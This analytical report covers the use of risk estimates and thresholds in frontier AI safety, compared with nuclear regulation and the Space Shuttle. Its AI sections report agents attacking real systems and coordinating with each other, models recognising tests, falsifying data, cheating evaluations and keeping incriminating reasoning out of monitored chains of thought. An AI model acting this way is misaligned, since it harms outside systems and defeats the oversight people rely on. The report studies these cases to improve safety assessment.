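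Multiplying by an average safeguard failure rate can also understate the risk. When the same flaw causes misbehaviour and hides it, safeguards fail most often in the runs where they are needed. Anthropic tested whether its current safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably, and its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents. But one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because the model's faulty reasoning also misled the monitor.

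A count of actions also does not measure harm. The 19 actions AISI reported ranged from public messages offering to collaborate with other agents to the attempted insertion of malicious code. After ten runs without any identified harm, the chance that the next such run causes harm could still be as high as 26%. AISI says harm was avoided only narrowly in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, 15 outside systems installed the malicious software.

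### Agents that fail together

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

An analyst who treated the agents as separate trials would report a misbehaviour rate of 58%, with an interval from 56% to 61%. But the agents influenced one another, so it is more accurate to count the whole evaluation as a single trial with one failure, which gives a 95% interval from 2.5% to 100%.

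Correlated failures can also make the worst batch of agents far worse without changing the average failure rate, so a limit on the average would not distinguish them from independent failures. For example, suppose agents run in batches of 1,200 and each has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving. If they fail independently, one or two misbehave in a typical batch, and staff can deal with them. If 700 fail together in one batch out of 583, the average is the same, but those 700 can divide up the work and persist where a single agent would have stopped.

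Newer models may be less likely to try to contact other agents. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol tasks similar to those in the incident, 43% of the sampled runs contained speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cautions that its measurements don't cover communication between agents working for the same user, which it had noticed in internal use.

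### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs that it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra for three days before its release. According to OpenAI, in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo considered such low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

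If Astra recognised half of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, its true rate would be twice the measured one, or 0.34%. Evaluators could correct for that. But models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. If Astra had recognised 99% of the tests without writing this down, the same 17 cases would imply a true rate of 17%, and nobody could discover this by reading its reasoning.

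A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, because it may attack targets it believes are simulated but would otherwise leave alone. AISI calls this the main limitation of its 29.2% result. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that it is in a simulation, the result is much less useful for predicting its behaviour in the real world.

Anthropic's investigation makes the result hard to dismiss on those grounds. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated repeat of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer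 models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one, but says that other gaps probably remain. Evaluators can estimate rates only for the kinds of failure they have thought to test for.

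### Weak elicitation and disputed scores

GPT-5.5 may have scored zero in AISI's simulation because it held back or because it lacked the skill to complete the attack. If it lacked the skill, a more capable successor with the same tendencies would score higher, and GPT-5.5 itself might too with better tools. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on prompting, tool integrations and the other systems it interacts with.

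AISI's newest cyber test shows how quickly a judgement about AI models' abilities can go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

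According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI regards the results as a minimum because it thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve them. But the test was also too easy in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Incomplete elicitation and errors like that one bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

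Cheating affects both misbehaviour rates and capability scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked attempted it. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. Asking the models whether they cheated doesn't help much, because their answers often don't disclose it.

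METR had this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times, solving it honestly eight times, cheating four times and failing eight times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the scoring, the task is therefore beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or within it. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to results from many such tasks and finding the task length at which it crosses 50%. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, a small change in the scores greatly changes that estimate.

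Capability thresholds are therefore open to the same dispute. If a company set one at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it on METR's lowest figure and above it on the other two. The company would have to decide in advance how to count cheating, just as it would have to choose a baseline for a risk estimate.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are too rare to turn up in a few hundred test questions but still happen regularly over millions of uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to estimate how often they happen. Testers estimate the probability that each question will produce a bad answer, rather than checking a single answer to it. They do this either by asking the question many times or by calculating from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words.

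Testers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then plot the logarithm of the share of questions above each score. According to extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict record floods, the top end of this plot is roughly a straight line for many kinds of data. Testers fit a line to the highest-scoring questions and extend it to estimate the score that only one question in a million should exceed.

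In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 test questions has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the tenth worst has a one in a million chance. Testers who asked each question once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers. If the line is extended, the worst question's probability becomes its square root with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. It reaches about 3% among 10,000 questions, 18% among 100,000 and 42% among a million.

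Jones and colleagues forecast risk for up to 1,000 times more questions than they had tested. In their tests on dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. An error of that size is acceptable for a model far below a risk threshold but not for one near it, and about one forecast in seven had a larger error. The method also assumes that users' questions come from the same population as the test questions, but a determined attacker's questions do not.

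Applying the method to agents is harder because a single run can take hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. By the rule of three, showing that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of that length takes 3,000 runs without misbehaviour, which would cost about $500,000. A large developer could afford this for a few kinds of task, but not for every kind its customers might set.

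OpenAI has tried a different approach, using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produce a new ending, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. Astra's rate is therefore about one in 1,600 tasks. If we treat the flags as independent, the interval for that rate is roughly one in 2,300 to one in 1,100, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the two models.

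The forecast's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulation is. OpenAI asked an AI judge to pick the real ending from each pair, and it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. The simulation also adds only a single new turn, which can't show how an agent behaves after hours of setbacks, and OpenAI's staff are not typical customers. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

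The comparison between Astra and Sol may also overstate the improvement, because the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the share of serious actions the monitor caught was only 47% as large for Astra as for Sol, there would be no real difference between the models. OpenAI would need to check a sample by some other means to know how much of the improvement is real.

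### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasts of human extinction from AI lack any sound basis. Forecasters have no record of similar events to draw on, and no theory of AI comparable to the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. They have to rely on their own judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can tell a one in 100 chance from a one in 10,000 chance of something unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a contested guess is not such a reason.

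The 200-fold disagreement among the biological forecasters gives them some support, since no events are likely to settle it soon.

The best reply is that the point holds for extinction but not for every risk. A developer that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it states a probability. More importantly, many of the steps that lead to a disaster are common enough to count. If one forecaster expects a serious unauthorised action in every 1,600 coding tasks and another expects one in every 160, a busy developer could quickly find out whether 16,000 tasks produce closer to 10 or 100. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, so it could publish forecasts before a release and compare them with the monitoring results. A series of such comparisons would provide the record that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing, at least for ordinary misbehaviour.

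It would not show how often misbehaviour turns into catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds for that step, and a risk threshold that depends on it can reasonably inform a decision but not determine it. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Better monitoring and more secure test environments are examples, since they are worth having whether the chance of disaster is one in 100 or one in a million. Whether to release a particular model is harder to decide this way, because the answer may depend on which figure is right.

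### Safety cases and numerical confidence

Decision-makers can use a safety case to decide without a single estimate of total risk. The writer states an overall claim, breaks it into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. Reviewers then look for anything that would defeat the argument. In 2024, AISI announced plans to sketch safety cases for loss of control.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains material for such a case. The claim would be that Astra, released with its safeguards, is unlikely to do serious harm by exceeding its authority. OpenAI mainly argues that the model seldom tries to, citing its new tests and the coding simulation. Monitors watch for misbehaviour as a further layer of protection. The evidence against the claim includes AISI's simulated attacks and the decline in what monitors can learn from the model's reasoning. In a revision of 9 September 2026,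 OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Laying the case out like this shows a weakness that is hard to see when test results are presented separately. The low flag count and part of the protection after release both depend on monitoring Astra's chain of thought. If that reasoning became uninformative, both would weaken at once. A reviewer should therefore give them less weight than two independent pieces of evidence.

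Safety cases for frontier models are also becoming harder to write. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI could hardly make that argument now, since GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into Zero Energy every time. It would have to argue that the model won't attack without authorisation, or that something will stop it, and the evidence for this comes from misbehaviour rates in tests, which predict behaviour in deployment poorly.

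A regulator might still ask how confident the company is in the argument as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why that figure matters:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of a serious incident at 0.01%. Reviewers are 95% confident that the argument is sound, and think the chance would be 10% if it were unsound. The total is about 0.5%, which is 50 times the safety case's figure, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. To stay below a limit of 0.1%, the reviewers would need to be about 99% confident. Justifying that confidence would take a record of about 300 comparable safety cases, all of them sound, and frontier AI has nothing close to that.

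Researchers have tried to calculate confidence in an argument from its structure. Graydon and Holloway (2017) of NASA reviewed the proposed techniques and showed that they could produce implausible results. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. They found it difficult, but making the estimates helped to improve the argument.

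A safety case can include a numerical confidence level, but for now that number mostly reflects the reviewers' judgement. It is most credible for narrow claims that can be checked by counting, such as how often a monitor catches a planted violation. For the overall claim, a regulator would learn more by asking several reviewers to give their figures separately and explain where they differ. If one reviewer says 99% and another says 80%, the implied risk in the example ranges from about 0.1% to 2%, and the regulator knows from their explanations which part of the argument needs more evidence before release.

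## Nuclear power and the Space Shuttle: how two agencies came to rely on risk estimates

In the early 1970s, American nuclear regulators needed to estimate how often a reactor core would melt, although no large commercial reactor had ever melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent the five decades since improving these estimates and now uses them in many decisions, but it never decides a licence on an estimate alone. While NASA was flying the Space Shuttle, its managers quoted a risk more than a thousand times too low, even though its engineers had much better estimates.

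### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The early nuclear rules assessed safety without considering how probable an event was, an approach that Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls deterministic. Designers had to show that a plant would survive a fixed list of accidents, including a sudden break in its largest cooling pipe.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents. His team drew event trees, which branch wherever a safety system could work or fail, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to individual pumps, valves and human errors. Using failure rates for these components, many from other industries, the team calculated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.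 American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of only about 200 years at the time. By the rule of three, 200 years without a meltdown showed only that the rate was below about one per 67 years of operation.

The study's summary for the public said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis said the summary described the study poorly. The group thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But it could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low, and it believed the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

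Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break the rules focused on. The NRC could have used this ranking of dangers before the accident, even though nobody could vouch for the estimate of total risk.

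### From safety goals to numerical limits

In 1986 the NRC set goals for how much risk nuclear plants may add. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the chance of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. Americans then had about a one in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the goal came to about one in two million a year. A second goal applied the same 0.1% limit to deaths from cancer.

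To compare a plant directly with these goals, analysts would have to model each accident all the way to the doses people receive, including the effects of weather and evacuation. The NRC lets them stop earlier in the accident sequence. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) uses the yearly rate of core damage as a stand-in for cancer deaths. For early deaths, it uses the yearly rate of large releases of radioactive material that happen before people nearby can evacuate. The guideline totals are one in 10,000 a year for core damage and one in 100,000 a year for large early releases.

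Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation as an unusual example of indirect use, because the NRC consults its safety goals when deciding whether all plants need new safety measures. The NRC also uses the derived limits directly when an operator wants to change a particular plant. It prepared for this in 1995 with a policy statement that called for more use of probabilistic risk assessment, its term for risk models like Rasmussen's, as far as methods and data allowed. One stated purpose was to remove unnecessary conservatism from the rules. This gave operators a reason to pay for better estimates, which might let them drop costly requirements. AI developers have no comparable incentive as long as better risk estimates can't relax any of their obligations.

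### Assessing a change to a plant

The NRC published its method for these decisions in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 1998) and still uses a revised version. The table gives the numerical criteria per million reactor-years. A change has to meet the criteria for both core damage and releases.

| Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | How the NRC normally responds |
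|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total risk |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers the change only if the plant's totals are below 100 for core damage and 10 for releases |
| Above 10 | Above 1 | Does not normally consider the change |

Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators, and its licence allows one to be out of service for three days at a time. The operator wants 14 days, so that it can do major repairs without shutting down the reactor. It expects to use the extra 11 days once a year. (All the plant's figures are invented.) The risk model gives 40 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years normally and 240 while a generator is out. The increase, averaged over the year, is

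(240 − 40) × 11/365 = 6.0 per million reactor-years

This is in the middle row of the table, and the new total of 46 is below 100. If one core-damage accident in 20 leads to a large early release, releases rise by 0.3 to a total of 2.3, which is also acceptable for the middle row. The NRC would therefore consider the change.

The NRC would then consider matters that the calculation doesn't settle. While one generator is being repaired, a failure of the other would leave the plant without its normal emergency power. The operator might offer to bring in a portable generator during repairs. If that lowered the rate during repairs from 240 to 70, the increase would shrink to 0.9 and the change would move to the top row. But the NRC prefers permanent equipment to temporary measures, and would ask the operator to justify relying on the portable generator.

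An error in the risk model could also change the result. If taking a generator out of service raised the rate by 400 rather than 200, the increase would be 12, and the NRC would not normally consider the application. Reviewers therefore give an application more scrutiny the closer its figures are to a boundary.

Companies can't use a series of small changes to get around the limits, because the NRC expects the decision process to track their cumulative effect. This addresses the kind of risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum described for AI releases. Cumulative risk can be tracked at a nuclear plant because each plant has one operator and one risk model, whereas the risk from AI accumulates across competing companies.

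### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

In a 1999 white paper, the NRC rejected "risk-based" decisions, which it defined as those that rest solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment. Its own decisions are "risk-informed", meaning that it weighs risk estimates alongside engineering judgement and considers a risk threshold without letting it determine the decision.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 requires a change to satisfy five principles, only one of which concerns the size of the risk increase. The change must also comply with existing regulations or come with an exemption request, keep sufficient safety margins, preserve defence in depth, and allow the operator to monitor its effects. A safety margin is the difference between what equipment can withstand and what engineers expect it to face. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to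 disaster. In a nuclear plant, these include equipment that prevents core damage, a containment building that traps radioactive material if prevention fails, and plans to shelter or evacuate people if the containment leaks.

An operator who took a risk estimate at face value could argue that some of these layers are wasteful, for example that a plant doesn't need such a robust containment if core damage is rare enough. The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have let operators remove every measure whose safety benefits didn't justify its costs. It chose a stricter policy because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. A risk model includes only the failures that somebody has thought of, and defence in depth gives some protection against the others.

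The NRC describes the boundaries between the rows as "intentionally blurry", so its staff can accept a change slightly above a limit or refuse one below it. Operators with authority to approve certain changes themselves don't have this discretion, and must submit any change that exceeds the limits to the NRC. For these changes, the limits determine when the NRC must review a change but only inform its decision. AI regulators could use the same arrangement before risk estimates are good enough to determine whether a model is released.

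### What made greater reliance possible

Component failures are common enough to count. If 100 plants each test two diesel generators every month, they record 2,400 starts a year. Even if only one start in 200 fails, analysts see about 12 failures a year and soon have a usable failure rate. The NRC also keeps a database of common-cause failures, in which several components fail for the same reason, because multiplying the components' individual failure probabilities is misleading in those cases. Since 1979, the NRC has also analysed near misses at plants and estimated how close each came to core damage.

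The NRC used expert elicitation for steps with few or no data, such as how molten fuel would damage a containment. Its 1990 study of five plants included the experts' disagreements in its calculation and gave a range for the total risk. This corrected the fault that Lewis's group had criticised most, although the range still depended on the experts' judgement.

Professional societies wrote standards for the risk models. The NRC endorsed, with some exceptions, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (Federal Register, 2020). The standard sets requirements for each part of a risk model, and engineers from outside the plant review the model against them. The NRC demands more of a model the more a decision depends on it. An operator can analyze a hazard roughly if it clearly wouldn't change the decision. If it could, the operator has to model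 the hazard to an endorsed standard where one exists.

The NRC also has its own risk models, 67 of which together represent every operating American plant. Its analysts can therefore question an operator's estimate without starting from the operator's assumptions. However, only 23 of the models covered fires by 2024.

Separate NRC guidance on uncertainty distinguishes between uncertain input figures, uncertain modelling choices and hazards missing from the model. Analysts check whether a plausible alternative assumption would move a result across a limit. They can estimate a range for the inputs and try several models, but they can't reliably calculate a range for the risk from hazards they have overlooked. The NRC deals with those hazards mainly through safety margins and defence in depth.

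### The estimates compared with the accident record

By 2025, commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect about one. Five reactor cores had melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

These figures are stronger evidence against the estimate if Fukushima counts as three accidents rather than one. If the true average were one accident, three or more would happen about 8% of the time, and five or more only 0.4% of the time. But the 0.4% figure assumes that the five reactors failed independently, and a single tsunami disabled all three at Fukushima. A worldwide count is also not a fair test of the estimate, because Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design without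 a comparable containment structure.

American plants are a better comparison, but they have run for only about 5,000 reactor-years, with one meltdown. That record is compatible with any meltdown rate from one in 900 to one in 200,000 per reactor-year. The NRC's guideline of one in 10,000 is well inside this range, so half a century of operation hasn't shown whether American plants meet it. Confidence in the estimates comes mostly from the component data and the scrutiny of the models.

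Fukushima exposed a weakness in that approach. The plant had many emergency generators, and an analyst who multiplied their separate failure rates would have found it extremely unlikely that nearly all would fail at once. But a wave about 14 metres high flooded most of them, along with the equipment that distributed their power. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had designed its defences for a wave less than half as high. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but its managers asked for further study before building new defences, and the company had no rule that forced it to act on the better estimate.

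After the accident, the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators and reassess their earthquake and flood hazards. The portable equipment is useful no matter what disables the permanent equipment, even if the cause is not in the risk model.

### The licensing rules of 2026

The NRC's newest licensing framework, Part 53, took effect in April 2026 as an optional route for new reactors. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using comprehensive risk metrics acceptable to the NRC. They can't rely on a single piece of equipment, human action or procedure to deal with the accidents assessed with these metrics. A fixed radiation limit still applies to a separate set of design accidents.

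In its response to public comments on Part 53, the NRC (2026) called the 1986 safety goals one acceptable approach and said applicants may propose others. One commenter had asked for an actual number for acceptable risk, while another wanted the whole requirement deleted. The NRC refused both and said that no single requirement governs whether a plant is "safe enough". This flexibility suits new types of reactor, for which core damage may not be a meaningful event. But it lets an applicant propose the measure that its design does best on, so NRC staff have to judge the choice of measure as well as the result.

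The same document describes a proposed rule under which a 25% change in a safety margin would have triggered a new review. A commenter warned that this threshold might lead designers to avoid claiming or building in margins that could trigger a review. The NRC agreed that a specific figure might cause problems in practice and moved the matter from the rule into guidance.

Other changes would give risk estimates more influence. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the NRC proposed in 2026, would let operators cite small changes in the estimated risk of core damage and large early releases as evidence that a modification doesn't need the agency's prior approval. The NRC refused to allow this use of risk estimates in 1999. If the proposal becomes final, whether the NRC reviews a modification at all could depend on an estimate.

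Better models make this more defensible than it was in 1999, but the proposal also had other motives. It carries out a May 2025 executive order directing the NRC to revise its regulations and adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible. The NRC expects the whole package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion. Agencies can come to rely on risk estimates because the estimates have improved or because relying on them is cheaper, but only improved estimates make decisions safer.

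### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA had avoided numerical risk estimates for years. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home safely was below 5%. NASA's leadership feared that publishing such figures would do irreparable harm, so the agency turned to methods that listed possible failures without adding up their probabilities. Apollo then landed six crews, so the estimate was probably far too pessimistic, but by dropping these calculations NASA lost the chance to find out why.

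In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight, with engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at a risk of one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

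The managers could have checked their figure against past experience. The range safety officer, who was responsible for public safety during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, excluding the early flights of new designs, and that special care might bring the rate below one in 100. NASA officials treated the need for a safe rocket as evidence of its safety, replying that those earlier rockets had carried no people and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was necessarily very close to one.

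Feynman also asked three engineers and their manager to write down separately the chance that a main engine failure would keep the shuttle from completing a flight. The engineers' answers were about one in 200 or one in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it and, when Feynman pressed him, said one in 100,000.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. That is about one loss in 68 flights, with an uncertainty interval from one in 560 to one in 19. If the managers' risk estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

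*Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), by Hamlin and colleagues at NASA, used what the agency had learned over three decades to recalculate the risk of the earlier flights. It estimated the risk at about one in 12 for the first flight, about one in ten around the time of *Challenger*, and about one in 90 by the end of the programme. At one in ten, the chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss was only 8%, so either NASA had been lucky or the retrospective estimates are somewhat high. No one could have produced these estimates in 1981, because they include dangers that engineers fully understood only after the accidents.

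### A limit of one in 270

When NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to take astronauts to the International Space Station, it limited the acceptable chance of losing a crew to one in 270 for a 210-day mission. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA had no consistent way to assess this risk, so it was unclear how much risk NASA would tolerate.

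Before SpaceX first flew astronauts, in May 2020, NASA estimated the risk of losing the crew at one in 276. The requirement was one in 270, so the capsule passed by 2%, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Much of the estimated risk came from small meteoroids and orbital debris that might hit the capsule while it was docked. SpaceX would have to fly millions of missions to distinguish one in 276 from one in 270 by experience. The capsule has since carried crews about 20 times without a loss, which by the rule of three shows only that the risk is below about one in seven, with 95% confidence.

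The limit was still useful because it gave the designers a reason to improve protection against debris, which might otherwise have looked less urgent than the dangers of launch. NASA did not decide whether to fly a crew based on the limit alone. When thrusters on Boeing's capsule failed during its first crewed mission in June 2024, engineers could not predict how they would perform on the return trip. NASA brought the capsule back empty and kept the two astronauts on the station until a SpaceX capsule could return them.

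### Do binding thresholds reward low estimates?

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold tempts companies to produce low estimates, but the Shuttle's history shows that the temptation can exist without one. In 1986 NASA's managers had no numerical limit to meet, but they did have a launch schedule and a programme to defend, and their risk estimate was far too low.

A binding limit also tempts estimators to stop looking for risks once the estimate passes. We would equally expect an estimate of one in 276 against a limit of one in 270 if estimators had done this or if honest engineers had kept improving the capsule until it passed, so we can't tell which happened from one result. A regulator with many applications could at least check whether an improbably large number of them fall just inside the limit.

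Outside assessors helped in the nuclear case. Lewis's group had no stake in the Reactor Safety Study's conclusion, and within months of its report the NRC had stopped relying on the overall estimate. The range safety officer was also outside the Shuttle programme and had better evidence than its managers, but they could dismiss his figure. In a 1990 study commissioned by NASA, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat, and warned about damage from insulation falling off the external tank. Thirteen years later, a piece of that insulation broke a different part of *Columbia*'s heat protection. Outside assessment is therefore a weak remedy unless somebody has to respond to the findings. The assessors' independence also depends on who chooses and pays them.

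Splitting the estimate among assessors makes it harder for one person to aim for a particular total. Feynman's slips of paper worked for a similar reason, since the engineers answered before hearing their manager. But the method fails if the assessors are all biased in the same direction. If five assessors each lower their figure by 20%, the product falls to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the honest estimate, even though no single figure is outrageous.

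The person who combines the estimates also has a lot of power over the result. Suppose two assessors each examine a different generator and give it a one in 100 chance of failing when needed. Someone who assumes the failures are independent would put the chance of both failing at one in 10,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both generators, the true figure is about ten times higher, but neither assessor was asked about floods. In a biological attack, a laboratory automation service could similarly make several steps easier at once. Splitting the estimate among assessors works only if somebody independent also controls the risk model that combines their answers.

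A regulator's own estimate can fail too, though it seems the strongest protection. In late 2001 the NRC suspected that nozzles in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were cracking. Its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid, leaving a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the levels the NRC generally accepted.

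Part of the problem was that the NRC depended on the company for information. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency about the condition of the lid. An AI regulator with its own risk model would have the same problem if it relied on the developer's account of how customers use a system or how often its safeguards fail. To avoid this, it would need access to the underlying records and the right to run its own tests.

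If the NRC had been bound by a strict limit instead of using its discretion, it would have had to shut Davis-Besse even on the flawed estimate. The NRC could reasonably argue that a strict limit would also shut safe plants whenever an estimate was too high. As a compromise, a regulator could be allowed to refuse an application that meets the limit but required to publish its reasons before approving one that does not.

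### How far the comparison with AI holds

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and AISI brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers and researchers. According to the OECD's summary, some participants cautioned against comparing AI with those industries because frontier AI is new, constantly changing and general-purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

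The reply is fair about experience of disasters. Rasmussen's team had no meltdown of a large commercial reactor to learn from, and its first estimate was still useful for ranking dangers. But the team could use failure rates for pumps and valves that engineers had operated for decades, and an AI model has no parts with a comparable record. Researchers can measure how often a filter misses a harmful request or how often a novice completes a laboratory task, but these rates change with each new model and each new method of attack. The NRC requires a plant's risk model to match the plant as built and operated. This is practical because most reactors change slowly, whereas an AI developer might have to redo much of its estimate several times a year.

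The objection that AI is general-purpose is stronger. Nearly every serious reactor accident involves damage to the core, so the NRC can cover thousands of possible causes with one limit on core damage. AI harms have no such event in common. A stolen database, a homemade virus and an agent that attacks the wrong company share little before the harm occurs. Regulators would need to identify a separate intermediate event for each hazard, such as a novice producing a working pathogen, and have some evidence of how often that event leads to harm.

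Deliberate attacks are a further difficulty, which nuclear regulators have not solved either. The NRC's estimates of core damage leave out sabotage. For security, the agency describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and help from insiders, and tests the guards in mock attacks. It doesn't multiply the results by the probability of an attack. Even the agency with the longest experience of risk estimates therefore uses something closer to a capability threshold when the danger comes from people who can choose when to attack. Better accident data would not have changed this, which matters for AI because much of the risk that developers worry about is misuse.

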